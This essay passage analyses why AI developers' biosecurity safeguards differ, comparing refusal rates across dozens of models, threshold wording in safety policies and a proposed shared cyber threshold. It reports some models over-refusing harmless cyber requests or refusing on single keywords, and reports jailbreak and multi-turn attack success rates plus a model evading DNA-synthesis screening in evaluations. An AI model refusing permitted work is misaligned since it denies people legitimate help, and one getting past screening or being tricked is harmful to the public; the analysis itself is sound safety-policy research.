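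OpenAI and Google show similar jumps, Alibaba a smaller one, and Mistral none.

| Company | Weaker or older models | Stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4: 28.1%; Haiku 4.5: 41.1% | Eight Opus and Sonnet models: 90–96% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 series: 11–26% | GPT-5 series: 47–73% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 series: 9–12% | Gemini 3 series: 45–54% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B: under 30% | Qwen3.5, Qwen3.7 Max: 30–33% |
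| Mistral | Medium 3.1: 9–10% | Medium 3.5: 9–10% |

Newer models are usually more capable too, so the jumps might reflect growing concern about misuse rather than capability. But release date can't explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI released in the same month, April 2025. The stronger model at reasoning, o3, refused 73.1% of the dangerous prompts, while GPT-4.1 refused at most about 26%. OpenAI was also still serving its GPT-4 models with light protection in April 2026, although it could have added the better safeguards it had by then. That fits the capability explanation, but a company may also see little commercial reason to improve a product it will soon retire.

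RefusalBench, the protein-design test, supports the same conclusion. Weidener and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused its 15 openly harmful requests every time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused them only 10.7% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%, against 45.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Even a small model should be able to recognise an openly harmful request, so the companies probably chose to protect the small models less. They may have considered profit as well as danger, because a filter takes up a larger share of the margin on a cheap model.

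Model size doesn't always predict refusals. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, refused 59.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, more than the larger GPT-5 mini (46.9%). Gemini 3 Flash refused more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in May. OpenAI's o4-mini had a refusal rate within a percentage point of o3's.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to explain by capability. It scores almost the same as Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but it refused less than half as many dangerous prompts. Either Anthropic protects two equally dangerous models very differently, or Haiku 4.5, a small model, is less capable in biology than its score suggests. The second explanation is plausible because small models tend to store less specialist knowledge.

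Within a company, refusals also seem to rise in one jump rather than gradually as models become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused slightly more than the stronger Opus 4.8, and all eight strict Claude models are within about six points of one another. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, answered about 140 of the 398 dangerous prompts in at least four runs out of ten. GPT-5.5, released sixteen months later and far more capable, answered 137. A company would produce this pattern if it added a package of safeguards once its models reached a certain level of capability. Capability would then explain whether a model has the safeguards, but not how much they increase refusals.

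### Flagship models

The step is much higher at some companies than at others. Marshall and colleagues tested flagship models from four American companies in May 2026 and again on 2 July.

| Model | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |

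In May, the four flagship models spanned 49 points, more than half the 91-point range across all 52 models in BioTIER, even though all four were at or near the frontier.

The flagships' range is 54% of the total, but this doesn't mean that something other than capability explains more than half of the variation, because ranges aren't shares that add up to a total. The range within Anthropic is 68 points, or 75% of the total, and the two percentages add up to more than 100%. A range also depends only on the two most extreme models, so one unusual release can change it a lot.

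From Marshall and colleagues' results, we can infer how many of the dangerous prompts each of the 52 models answered in at least four runs out of ten. About 57% of the variance in these counts (the average squared distance from the mean) is between companies, and the other 43% is between models from the same company. With only ten companies, some variance between them would arise by chance, and a standard correction for this lowers the 57% to just under half.

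This calculation still doesn't measure capability's share of the variance. Some companies are stricter partly because their models are stronger, so capability may explain part of the variance between companies. Within a company, safeguards also vary with release date and product type. OpenAI made 23 of the 52 models, so it heavily influences the result.

Comparing models with similar capability scores is a more direct check. These six are within nine points of one another on Epoch AI's index.

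| Model | General capability | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.1 | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.4 | Just over 90% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (open-weight) | 145.8 | Under 30% |
| o3 | 147.3 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 73.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | Under 30% |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest capability score of the six models and one of the two lowest refusal rates. If general capability is even a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2.6 much lighter safeguards than Anthropic gave a less capable model a year earlier.

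The four companies' leading models behave more alike when the danger is obvious, and all of them refused at least 96% of RefusalBench's openly harmful requests. Much of the gap between them on BioTIER may therefore come from differing policies on ambiguous requests. But such policies can't fully explain Gemini's score. Even if Gemini answered all 149 of BioTIER's dual-use prompts in May, its score means that it also answered the equivalent of about 68 of the 249 most dangerous ones.

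Flagship models also differ in how well they resist deliberate attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards held on the models of two leading companies but failed on those of two others.

### Safeguards that changed while the model stayed the same

In May, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By July, it was 21 points lower. No new model was involved, so a difference in capability can't explain both results.

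SecureBio also attributes Gemini's rise to a new filter, which Google could presumably have added earlier. OpenAI and xAI loosened their safeguards over the same period, while Anthropic's barely changed.

Capability could explain all the changes only if the companies revised their estimates of danger in different directions within about seven weeks. The release of a stronger model elsewhere might have lowered GPT-5.5's marginal uplift, but it would have lowered Gemini's too, and Google changed its safeguards in the opposite direction from OpenAI.

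Companies can also update a model without changing its name, which might explain part of the change in Grok or GPT-5.5. Such updates are unlikely to explain Gemini's 28-point rise, because almost all of it came from outside the model.

Anthropic likewise loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after release, although the model was no less capable than before.

The four flagships' scores changed by an average of 14 points between the two rounds of testing, so a 10-point gap between two companies in one round may not last until the next. The gap of more than 60 points between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is much harder to dismiss as temporary.

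### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026, is nearly an example of a weak model from a careful company, but only in cybersecurity, where it was much less capable than its rivals. In biology its capability was close to theirs, so it can be used there to compare the safeguards of different companies at similar capability.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a refusal rate of 98.0% on BioTIER, higher than any score in SecureBio's own tests. The results are not directly comparable, because Meta used an older version of the benchmark with 501 prompts. Meta also ran the test itself, and developers can request the benchmark, so it could have tuned its safeguards to similar questions. But Meta's scores for two rival models are close to SecureBio's. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4% of prompts in Meta's test and 94.1% in SecureBio's, while GPT-5.4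 refused about 75% in Meta's and 73.3% in SecureBio's. This makes it less likely that Meta's method greatly inflated the result.

The next table combines Meta's April results with those in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July. The virology column shows results on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, and the design column shows how well a model uses specialist software for tasks such as protein design.

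| Model | Virology | Biological design | BioTIER refusals, measured by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 67.4 | 69.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.0% | 55.2 | 97.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 49.7% | 39.2 | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 62.4 | 57.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 41.6% | 36.0 | 21.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 score the same in virology, but their refusal rates differ by 28 points. The first Muse Spark was 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 in virology and 3 points ahead in design, but its refusal rate on dangerous prompts was 77 points higher. Capability could explain such a large gap only if a threshold for dangerous capability happened to fall between the two models' scores.

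Another of Meta's tests makes that less likely. Outside experts wrote tasks about obstacles that would stop a real attacker, such as acquiring and producing a biological agent. Without safeguards, Muse Spark scored at least half the available points on 8 of the 16 biological tasks, and these results contributed to Meta's "high risk" rating for it. But an unnamed open-weight model, which anyone could download, scored at least half the points on 9. The test is small, and Meta acknowledges that experts disagreed about how to score such tasks.

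BioTIER may understate how much companies differ. SecureBio has also marked which of the detailed laboratory questions in its virology test a model should refuse. Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 86.7% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 8.6% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused none.

Muse Spark lagged far behind in cybersecurity. It reproduced 43.5% of known software vulnerabilities in one test, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of ten simulated attacks on computer networks. Meta therefore judged its cyber risk to be moderate or lower even without special safeguards. Yet when Meta tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, it succeeded 9.0% of the time with Muse Spark and between 31.7% and 59.0% of the time with its three rivals. Muse Spark was the best protected of the four despite being the least capable,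 which is the opposite of what the capability explanation predicts.

Meta may have been stricter because refusing cyber requests would lose it less business than it would lose Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell programming tools to security professionals. The first Muse Spark powered a general chat assistant, and few of its users would have needed help with hacking. Muse Spark also refused 11.0% of harmless cyber requests, compared with 2.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.7% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 refused almost as many as Muse Spark.

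Some of Muse Spark's refusals may also have come from crude keyword matching. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, found that the model seemed to reject some prompts because of a single term, though he gave it only 21 prompts.

Despite its high refusal rate, the first version was also often tricked in a test covering many kinds of harmful request. Attackers that adapted over several messages succeeded 44.6% of the time, more often than they did against GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6. Meta reported a large improvement in version 1.1.

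The safeguards on Meta's models have gone from one extreme to the other. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, refused almost none of RefusalBench's openly harmful requests. Muse Spark, released sixteen months later, was much more capable, but Meta also did not publish its weights, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to capability.

### Open weights as a separate explanation

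An open-weight model can score poorly on BioTIER because it has no external filter. Its developer may also put less effort into training refusals, since users can remove them. Either could produce low scores even if the developer's models were as capable as anyone's and its leaders were just as worried about misuse.

OpenAI provides the best comparison because it makes both open-weight and closed models. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120B nearly matched the closed o3 in practical biological know-how, but it refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts against o3's 73.1%. Publishing the weights might explain this 26-point gap, but the gap may have as much to do with gpt-oss-120B being a smaller, cheaper model, since GPT-5 mini, which is closed, refused 46.9%.

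Gemini's results support the idea that filters matter a lot. In May, without a filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly less than gpt-oss-120B, the best open-weight model.

Open-weight models also differ from one another, which openness doesn't explain. Their BioTIER scores run from 5.6% to 47.1%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused 89.3% of RefusalBench's openly harmful requests, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused 1.3%. A developer can evidently train an open-weight model to refuse most such requests.

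### Capability and safety scores side by side

In late 2025, Concordia AI began publishing capability and safety scores for models from 15 developers. In the first round, safety mostly did not keep up with capability. Models that reason before answering scored far higher on capability than other models, but about the same on safety. On one biology test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

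This is evidence against the capability explanation across the industry, but it may hide differences between companies. OpenAI's reasoning models refuse far more of BioTIER's prompts than its GPT-4 models do. If other developers improved their models' reasoning without strengthening safeguards, an average would change little. Concordia AI's first results also predate Muse Spark and the changes to Gemini, so they are weak evidence about safeguards at the end of 2026.

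Greater capability can also raise refusal rates by making a model better at noticing danger. Wintermute and colleagues found that models with room to reason could identify more of the real threats in BioSecBench-Refusal, where the hazard is hidden in the files. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, an early analysis by LatchBio, a company involved in the test, found that GPT-5.5 and an earlier Grok model correctly refused 13% to 20% of these jobs, depending on how the researchers framed the request.

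Grok 4.6 did much better. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), it refused 59.2% of the hidden hazards and completed 64.8% of the legitimate jobs, and no other model in the test scored above 50% on both. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a filter. In one job, Grok identified a virus in a deliberately mislabelled file, and in another it detected that the user's cover story did not match the attached data.

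Better reasoning probably made this possible, but it doesn't seem to have been enough. LatchBio found the later version of Grok 4.6 significantly better at the task than the earlier versions it had tested. Since these were versions of the same model, much of the gain probably came from further safety training. A link between capability and refusals is evidence that companies match protection to danger only if they add safeguards because stronger models are more dangerous. Stronger models may instead be better at applying the safeguards they already have.

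### What a regression would need

A regression could in principle separate these influences by estimating how refusals change with one factor while holding the others constant. A simple version would be:

log-odds of refusal = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × release date + *d* × open weights + company effect + error

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusal to the chance of an answer. Using them keeps predicted refusal rates between 0% and 100%. The company effect is a separate number for each developer that measures how strict it is after accounting for the other factors. If capability explains most of the spread, *b* should be large and the company effects small, but the company effects should stay large if the companies' own priorities matter more.

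The regression behind RefusalBench's estimate for Anthropic can't show how much of the difference capability accounts for, because Weidener and colleagues did not include capability, release date or open weights. All four Anthropic models in the test were large and recent and had strict safeguards. Adding Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which have much lighter safeguards in BioTIER, would probably have reduced the estimate.

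Estimating how much of the difference capability accounts for requires a capability score for every model, and a full set is still missing. SecureBio's published biology scores, which cover models from nine companies over more than three years, would be a good start. But refusals hide how capable the strictest models are, which is why Meta left Claude out of its biology comparisons. A regression that dropped such models would lose many of the ones whose strictness it is meant to explain. The best solution would be for developers to let outside researchers test versions of their models without safeguards.

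Testing each model with more prompts doesn't make up for having few companies to compare. BioTIER sends each model 5,420 prompts, counting repeats, but they all test the safeguards of one model from one developer. RefusalBench shows the effect on the estimates. When Weidener and colleagues allowed only for similarities between answers to the same prompt, Anthropic's models had between 15 and 30 times the odds of refusing. When they allowed instead for similarities between answers from the same model, the range widened to between 6 and 78 times.

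Even with perfect scores, the factors would be hard to separate because they tend to change together:

- **Capability and date:** models improve with time, and so do the filters available to protect them.
- **Company and open weights:** Anthropic's models are all closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish theirs. Only a company that makes both kinds can show how much openness matters by itself.
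- **Capability and company:** a rich developer can afford both a stronger model and a larger safety team.

Publishing the weights is also one of the choices that a regression should help explain. A developer might publish a dangerous model's weights partly because it cares little about misuse. Treating openness as an outside influence would then understate how much the developer's priorities matter.

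The equation would also need to allow for a step, because a straight line would not fit a company that protects nothing below a certain level of capability and everything above it. Each company would need its own step, but most companies in BioTIER have three models or fewer, which is too few to estimate where the step is.

Comparing pairs of models could give a clearer answer than a larger regression. Researchers could send the same prompts on the same day to two models that one company released together, or to two equally capable models that different companies released in the same month. They could also record whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter. BioTIER already includes a few such pairs, and they show both a capability effect within companies and large differences between companies.

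### A rough estimate

Capability probably accounts for a substantial part of the spread in refusal rates, but less than half. The same company released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, and capability is the most plausible reason their refusal rates differ by more than 60 points. But roughly half the variance is between companies, and large gaps remain when their models are about equally capable. Some of the variance within companies also has other causes, such as a model's age and the type of product.

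The estimate covers all 52 models in BioTIER, including old and small ones. Capability probably explains most of the difference between a strict company's strongest and weakest models, but little of the difference between different companies' flagships.

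## How differing threshold judgments confound the comparison

Developers set their own capability thresholds, so a company's statement that its model is below the threshold reflects both measurement and judgment. The company has to choose where to set the threshold, which results count as evidence, and how sure it must be before acting.

A developer's judgment about what a threshold means can matter more than the capability it measures, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. The upper one, CB-2, then covered significant help to stronger teams in making weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card (the safety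 report published with a release) that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. It added that the upper threshold, read literally, already fitted "many models", including Opus 4.7. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind. That may have been sensible, but more testing could not have settled the matter, because the question was what "significant help" should mean.

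### The wording of the thresholds

The table compares the lower biological thresholds of four companies. The wording comes from METR's December 2025 collection, except Anthropic's, which comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Company | Whose uplift counts | Baseline | Trigger | When the company acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None stated (the upper threshold uses the best AI models of 2023) | Capability: significant help with known weapons | When it can't rule the threshold out |
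| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | The tools of 2021 | Capability: meaningful help with known threats | When it can't rule the threshold out |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Expected harm: an addition "at severe scale" | Some mitigations before the critical level |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill, with separate scenarios for experts | For the top threshold, whatever else could enable the attack | Uplift towards a listed attack scenario | When its assessment puts the model at the threshold |

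xAI relies more on numbers. METR found that its policy emphasises quantitative benchmarks far more than most, though xAI describes these as thresholds and metrics it "may utilize". An outsider can check a numerical threshold more easily than a phrase like "meaningful help". But someone still has to decide which score is dangerous, and xAI published Grok 4.1's biology results without assigning the model a risk level.

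The differences in the first two columns explain little of the companies' behaviour. Anterola and colleagues found that the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe roughly the same kind of attacker. Anthropic's policy states no baseline for its lower threshold. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Google with a world without generative AI, which are nearly the same baseline because few people used generative AI in 2021. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level.

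The difference in what triggers each company's threshold matters more. Suppose a model can talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, but hardly any beginners can get the virus. The model crosses OpenAI's threshold because its help is meaningful, but not Google's, because the expected harm has barely changed. Both companies could test this model honestly, get identical results and reach opposite conclusions.

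Some definitions also mix capability with safeguards. Microsoft rates a model's risk in this area as low if the model gives only information already public or does not respond to questions about such attacks. A highly capable model that refuses could therefore get the same rating as a weak model that answers, so the rating can't help determine whether weak capability explains light safeguards.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

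The standard example of precautionary activation is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model, the company ran planning trials, had experts probe the model, and tested it on virology tasks and on evading DNA-synthesis checks. It applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for ASL-3.

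A company that insisted on proof could have read the same evidence differently. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's uplift trials, people using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Both are just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the two results may not really differ from each other or from 2. Anthropic kept the safeguards on. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it did not have definitive evidence.

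Companies can apply different safeguards to equally capable models because they require different standards of proof. Suppose two companies agree that models become dangerous at 70 on some scale, and both can measure capability to within 15 points either way. The first adds strict safeguards when its model scores 55, because 70 is then within the margin of error. The second waits until its model scores 85, when the whole margin is at or above 70. If both models score 65, the first company's model will have strict safeguards and the second's will have light ones.

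In biology, a company could wait forever for proof that its model has crossed the threshold, because every permissible test covers only part of the process of making a weapon. If the company wants to conclude that the model is below the threshold, it can always point to a step that nobody has shown the model can help with.

### Three decisions in spring 2026

By the end of May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a leading model that scored at least twice as high as expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, but the three companies described the danger differently.

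In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. The company therefore applied classifiers and access controls that it considers at least as strong as ASL-3, and judged the remaining risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It ran only automated tests for the upper threshold, reasoning that Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already found to be below that threshold.

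OpenAI continued to rate GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its Critical Capability Level. Marshall and colleagues add that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold, which is set below the critical level, and that Google deployed precautionary mitigations on both models. So Google also acts before it has proof, but a rating of "below the critical level" doesn't show how much precaution it takes.

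Google and Anthropic might well have reached different verdicts if each had applied the other's criteria. Anthropic considers a virology score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 both scored about twice that. Under Anthropic's approach, Google would have had trouble ruling out danger on this evidence. Google had pointed to gaps in Gemini's answers at critical stages. Anthropic could have tried a similar argument for Opus 4.8, which scored 0.77 on one of two long virology tasks, just below the company's threshold of 0.80. Opus 4.8 also got DNA fragments past screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten.

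Google's verdict is harder to check than the other two. Expected harm depends not only on the model but also on how many people attempt an attack and how many would die, and nobody has good figures for those two numbers. Google's stated reason was the quality of Gemini's answers, which is a finding about capability. Outsiders can't reproduce the judgment that connects that finding to expected harm.

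Differing threshold judgments explain only part of the difference in safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both treated their models as potentially dangerous, but in May the models' refusal rates on BioTIER were 28 points apart. The two companies must have disagreed about what safeguards a dangerous model should have, or differed in their willingness to provide them. Threshold judgments could explain why GPT-5.5 refused more than Gemini in May, but by July Gemini refused more. Unless Google had privately revised its view of the danger, a model it considered below its threshold was then refusing more than one OpenAI treated as potentially dangerous.

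### One label, different safeguards

Even within Anthropic, the same threshold judgment has led to different safeguards. The company treated both Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the newer model got the expanded biological safeguards already used on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

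Those expanded safeguards resemble those in Anthropic's policy for the upper threshold, where the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic therefore seems to be adopting protections early for this threshold too, while maintaining that its models have not crossed it. A researcher who recorded only Anthropic's threshold judgments would see no difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

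In November 2026, Anthropic again decided that its newest model, released as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a trial in which participants worked with the model on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

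These results could support either verdict. The time savings are large and growing, but the poor feasibility scores suggest that the model can't yet replace a leading specialist. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case relied on that model's failures in strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance during exercises with people. Such failures are relevant, but it takes judgment to decide when they are no longer serious enough to keep a model below the threshold.

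### Honest disagreement and convenient judgment

Differing threshold judgments distort the comparison between companies. A company that honestly believes danger starts at a higher level of capability will put light safeguards on a capable model, and will look negligent next to a stricter rival. The comparison then understates how much capability explains, because the company is still matching its safeguards to the danger it sees.

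The opposite error arises when a company would rather not pay for safeguards. It can set a high capability threshold, require strong proof that a model has crossed it, and then announce that its own model falls below it. Anyone who accepts the announcement will count the model as weak and overestimate how much capability differences explain uneven safeguards.

The second problem can arise even when everyone is honest, because the company that decides whether to use the safeguards also pays for them. Take the hypothetical frontier model from earlier, whose safeguards averted 720 deaths a year but caused 60 by slowing research. Suppose they also cost the developer $20 million a year, and nobody is sure whether the model is dangerous at all. If a life is worth $10 million, the safeguards cost society $620 million a year and save it $7.2 billion a year if the model is dangerous, so they are worth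 having if the chance of danger is above about 9%. The developer would save only $72 million a year from the attacks prevented, so its threshold is about 28%. If everyone put the chance at 15%, the safeguards would be worth having for society, but the developer could still feel that the evidence was not yet strong enough.

A company can also benefit from judging its model dangerous, because doing so advertises how powerful the model is. Anthropic and OpenAI made judgments that committed them to costly safeguards, which is some evidence, though not proof, that those judgments were sincere.

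A threshold that a company set before testing is more credible than one it changed afterwards, because a later change may reflect convenience rather than honest judgment. Anthropic changed CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two days before it published the system card for Opus 4.8 and about a month after conceding that many models fitted the old wording. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons.

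In the system card, Anthropic called the new threshold wording a clarification and said its earlier arguments would work under either version. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening, because the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and ignores every other way of helping an attacker. Anthropic's changelog uses the word "revises". Mowshowitz is right that the bar is higher, and the timing looks bad. But Anthropic seems to have gained little from the change, because within weeks it was putting expanded biological safeguards on Fable 5 anyway. Anyone who looked only at the wording would probably judge the company too harshly.

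It would also help if companies stated in advance which results would change their minds, as Mowshowitz asks. A company that names a score and then acts when its model reaches it has shown that the threshold affects its decisions. Anthropic's mark of a twofold uplift in its trials comes close to this, but the company didn't treat results above or below it as decisive.

The most direct evidence would come from independent researchers testing several companies' models on the same tasks with the safeguards off. If Gemini 3.1 Pro helped people as much as Opus 4.8 did, Google could no longer attribute its lighter safeguards in May to a weaker model. The test would not show whether Google's judgment had been sincere. To assess that, one could check whether the company uses the same standard of proof when safeguards are cheap as when they are expensive, or whether it would accept the same argument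 from a competitor.

Differing threshold judgments explain the gaps among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better than they explain the gap between those three and the most permissive developers, such as Mistral. METR's December 2025 survey listed twelve companies with published safety policies, and Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were not among them. These four may have judged the danger privately, but a company that has published neither a threshold nor biology tests can't expect outsiders to assume it honestly disagrees about where the threshold lies.

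### What the written policies commit companies to

Vague policies make these judgments harder to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

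Some of the lowest scores are in the areas that matter most for threshold judgments. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a company doesn't say what risk it will tolerate, nobody can tell whether its threshold is in the right place. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. So most of these companies' written policies name no independent person to challenge a convenient judgment.

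The scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. A company with a vague policy could still make careful decisions. California's law may even encourage vagueness, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, and a company that promises less is less likely to violate its policy.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The old version had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals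 from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has instead made some promises conditional on what its rivals do. For example, it will match or exceed its competitors' risk reduction for a future class of highly capable models if it has strong evidence that all of those competitors can keep catastrophic risk contained. It will rarely have such evidence, so this promise may seldom apply.

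The change had little effect on the lower biological threshold, where Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. It matters more at the upper threshold, where Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Its own plan is to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share advice with policymakers. Crossing the upper threshold therefore commits the company to less than it recommends for the industry.

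GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's loosened promises as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic had the highest-scoring policy of the twelve, so its competitors can now cite the leader as a precedent.

### A common threshold for cyber misuse

Anterola and colleagues try to remove some of this discretion by deriving a minimum threshold for all companies, though each could still set a stricter one. For cyber misuse, they propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete all of the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

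| Model | Released | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

No model managed the full attack before 2026, so the first success marks a clear change. Everyone would have to use the same testing software and the same budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Models do better on this test with more tokens, so a company could otherwise keep its model below the threshold by stopping the test early.

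To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, the lower end is above zero after even one success, so a single run could still decide the result. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would be more robust. Mythos Preview would pass that test easily, but GPT-5.5 would fail because its two successes in ten give an interval of about 3% to 56%.

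They also estimate how much harm public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add. Their central figure is about $68 billion a year, which falls to about $18 billion if better defences cancel out all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing. Both figures are far above their $1 billion reference point, which comes from the definition of catastrophe in California's law. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the estimates leave out most of the benefits of AI for defenders. The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

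A shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added extra safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview was better at the simulated attack, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The company had said in 2025 that it did not yet know where to set one, and it dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

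A company without a formal threshold can still have strong safeguards. Anthropic put cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 in June, and when it released Opus 5.5 in September, it temporarily widened the margin against jailbreaks, accepting more false alarms. A comparison based on formal thresholds would miss these protections.

### Why biology has no common threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that nobody could yet defend a specific threshold. In cybersecurity, researchers can check their estimates against breach reports, known vulnerabilities and simulated attacks. For biological weapons, experts can estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at each stage, but sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check those estimates against.

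Tests also concentrate on the wrong stages. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Most tests measure planning and parts of enhancement, where models already do well, but attackers are more likely to fail at the physical stages. If an attacker would get the planning right 80% of the time without help, even perfect advice raises the overall chance of success by only a quarter. Raising the chance of success at a practical stage from 1% to 5% would multiply the overall chance by five.

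The practical barriers may also be lower than they look. An attacker who can't buy a pathogen might be able to make it or isolate it from nature, and having several routes raises the chance that at least one works. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Laboratory robots and AI design tools could lower the barriers further, so a threshold based on today's difficulties might soon be out of date.

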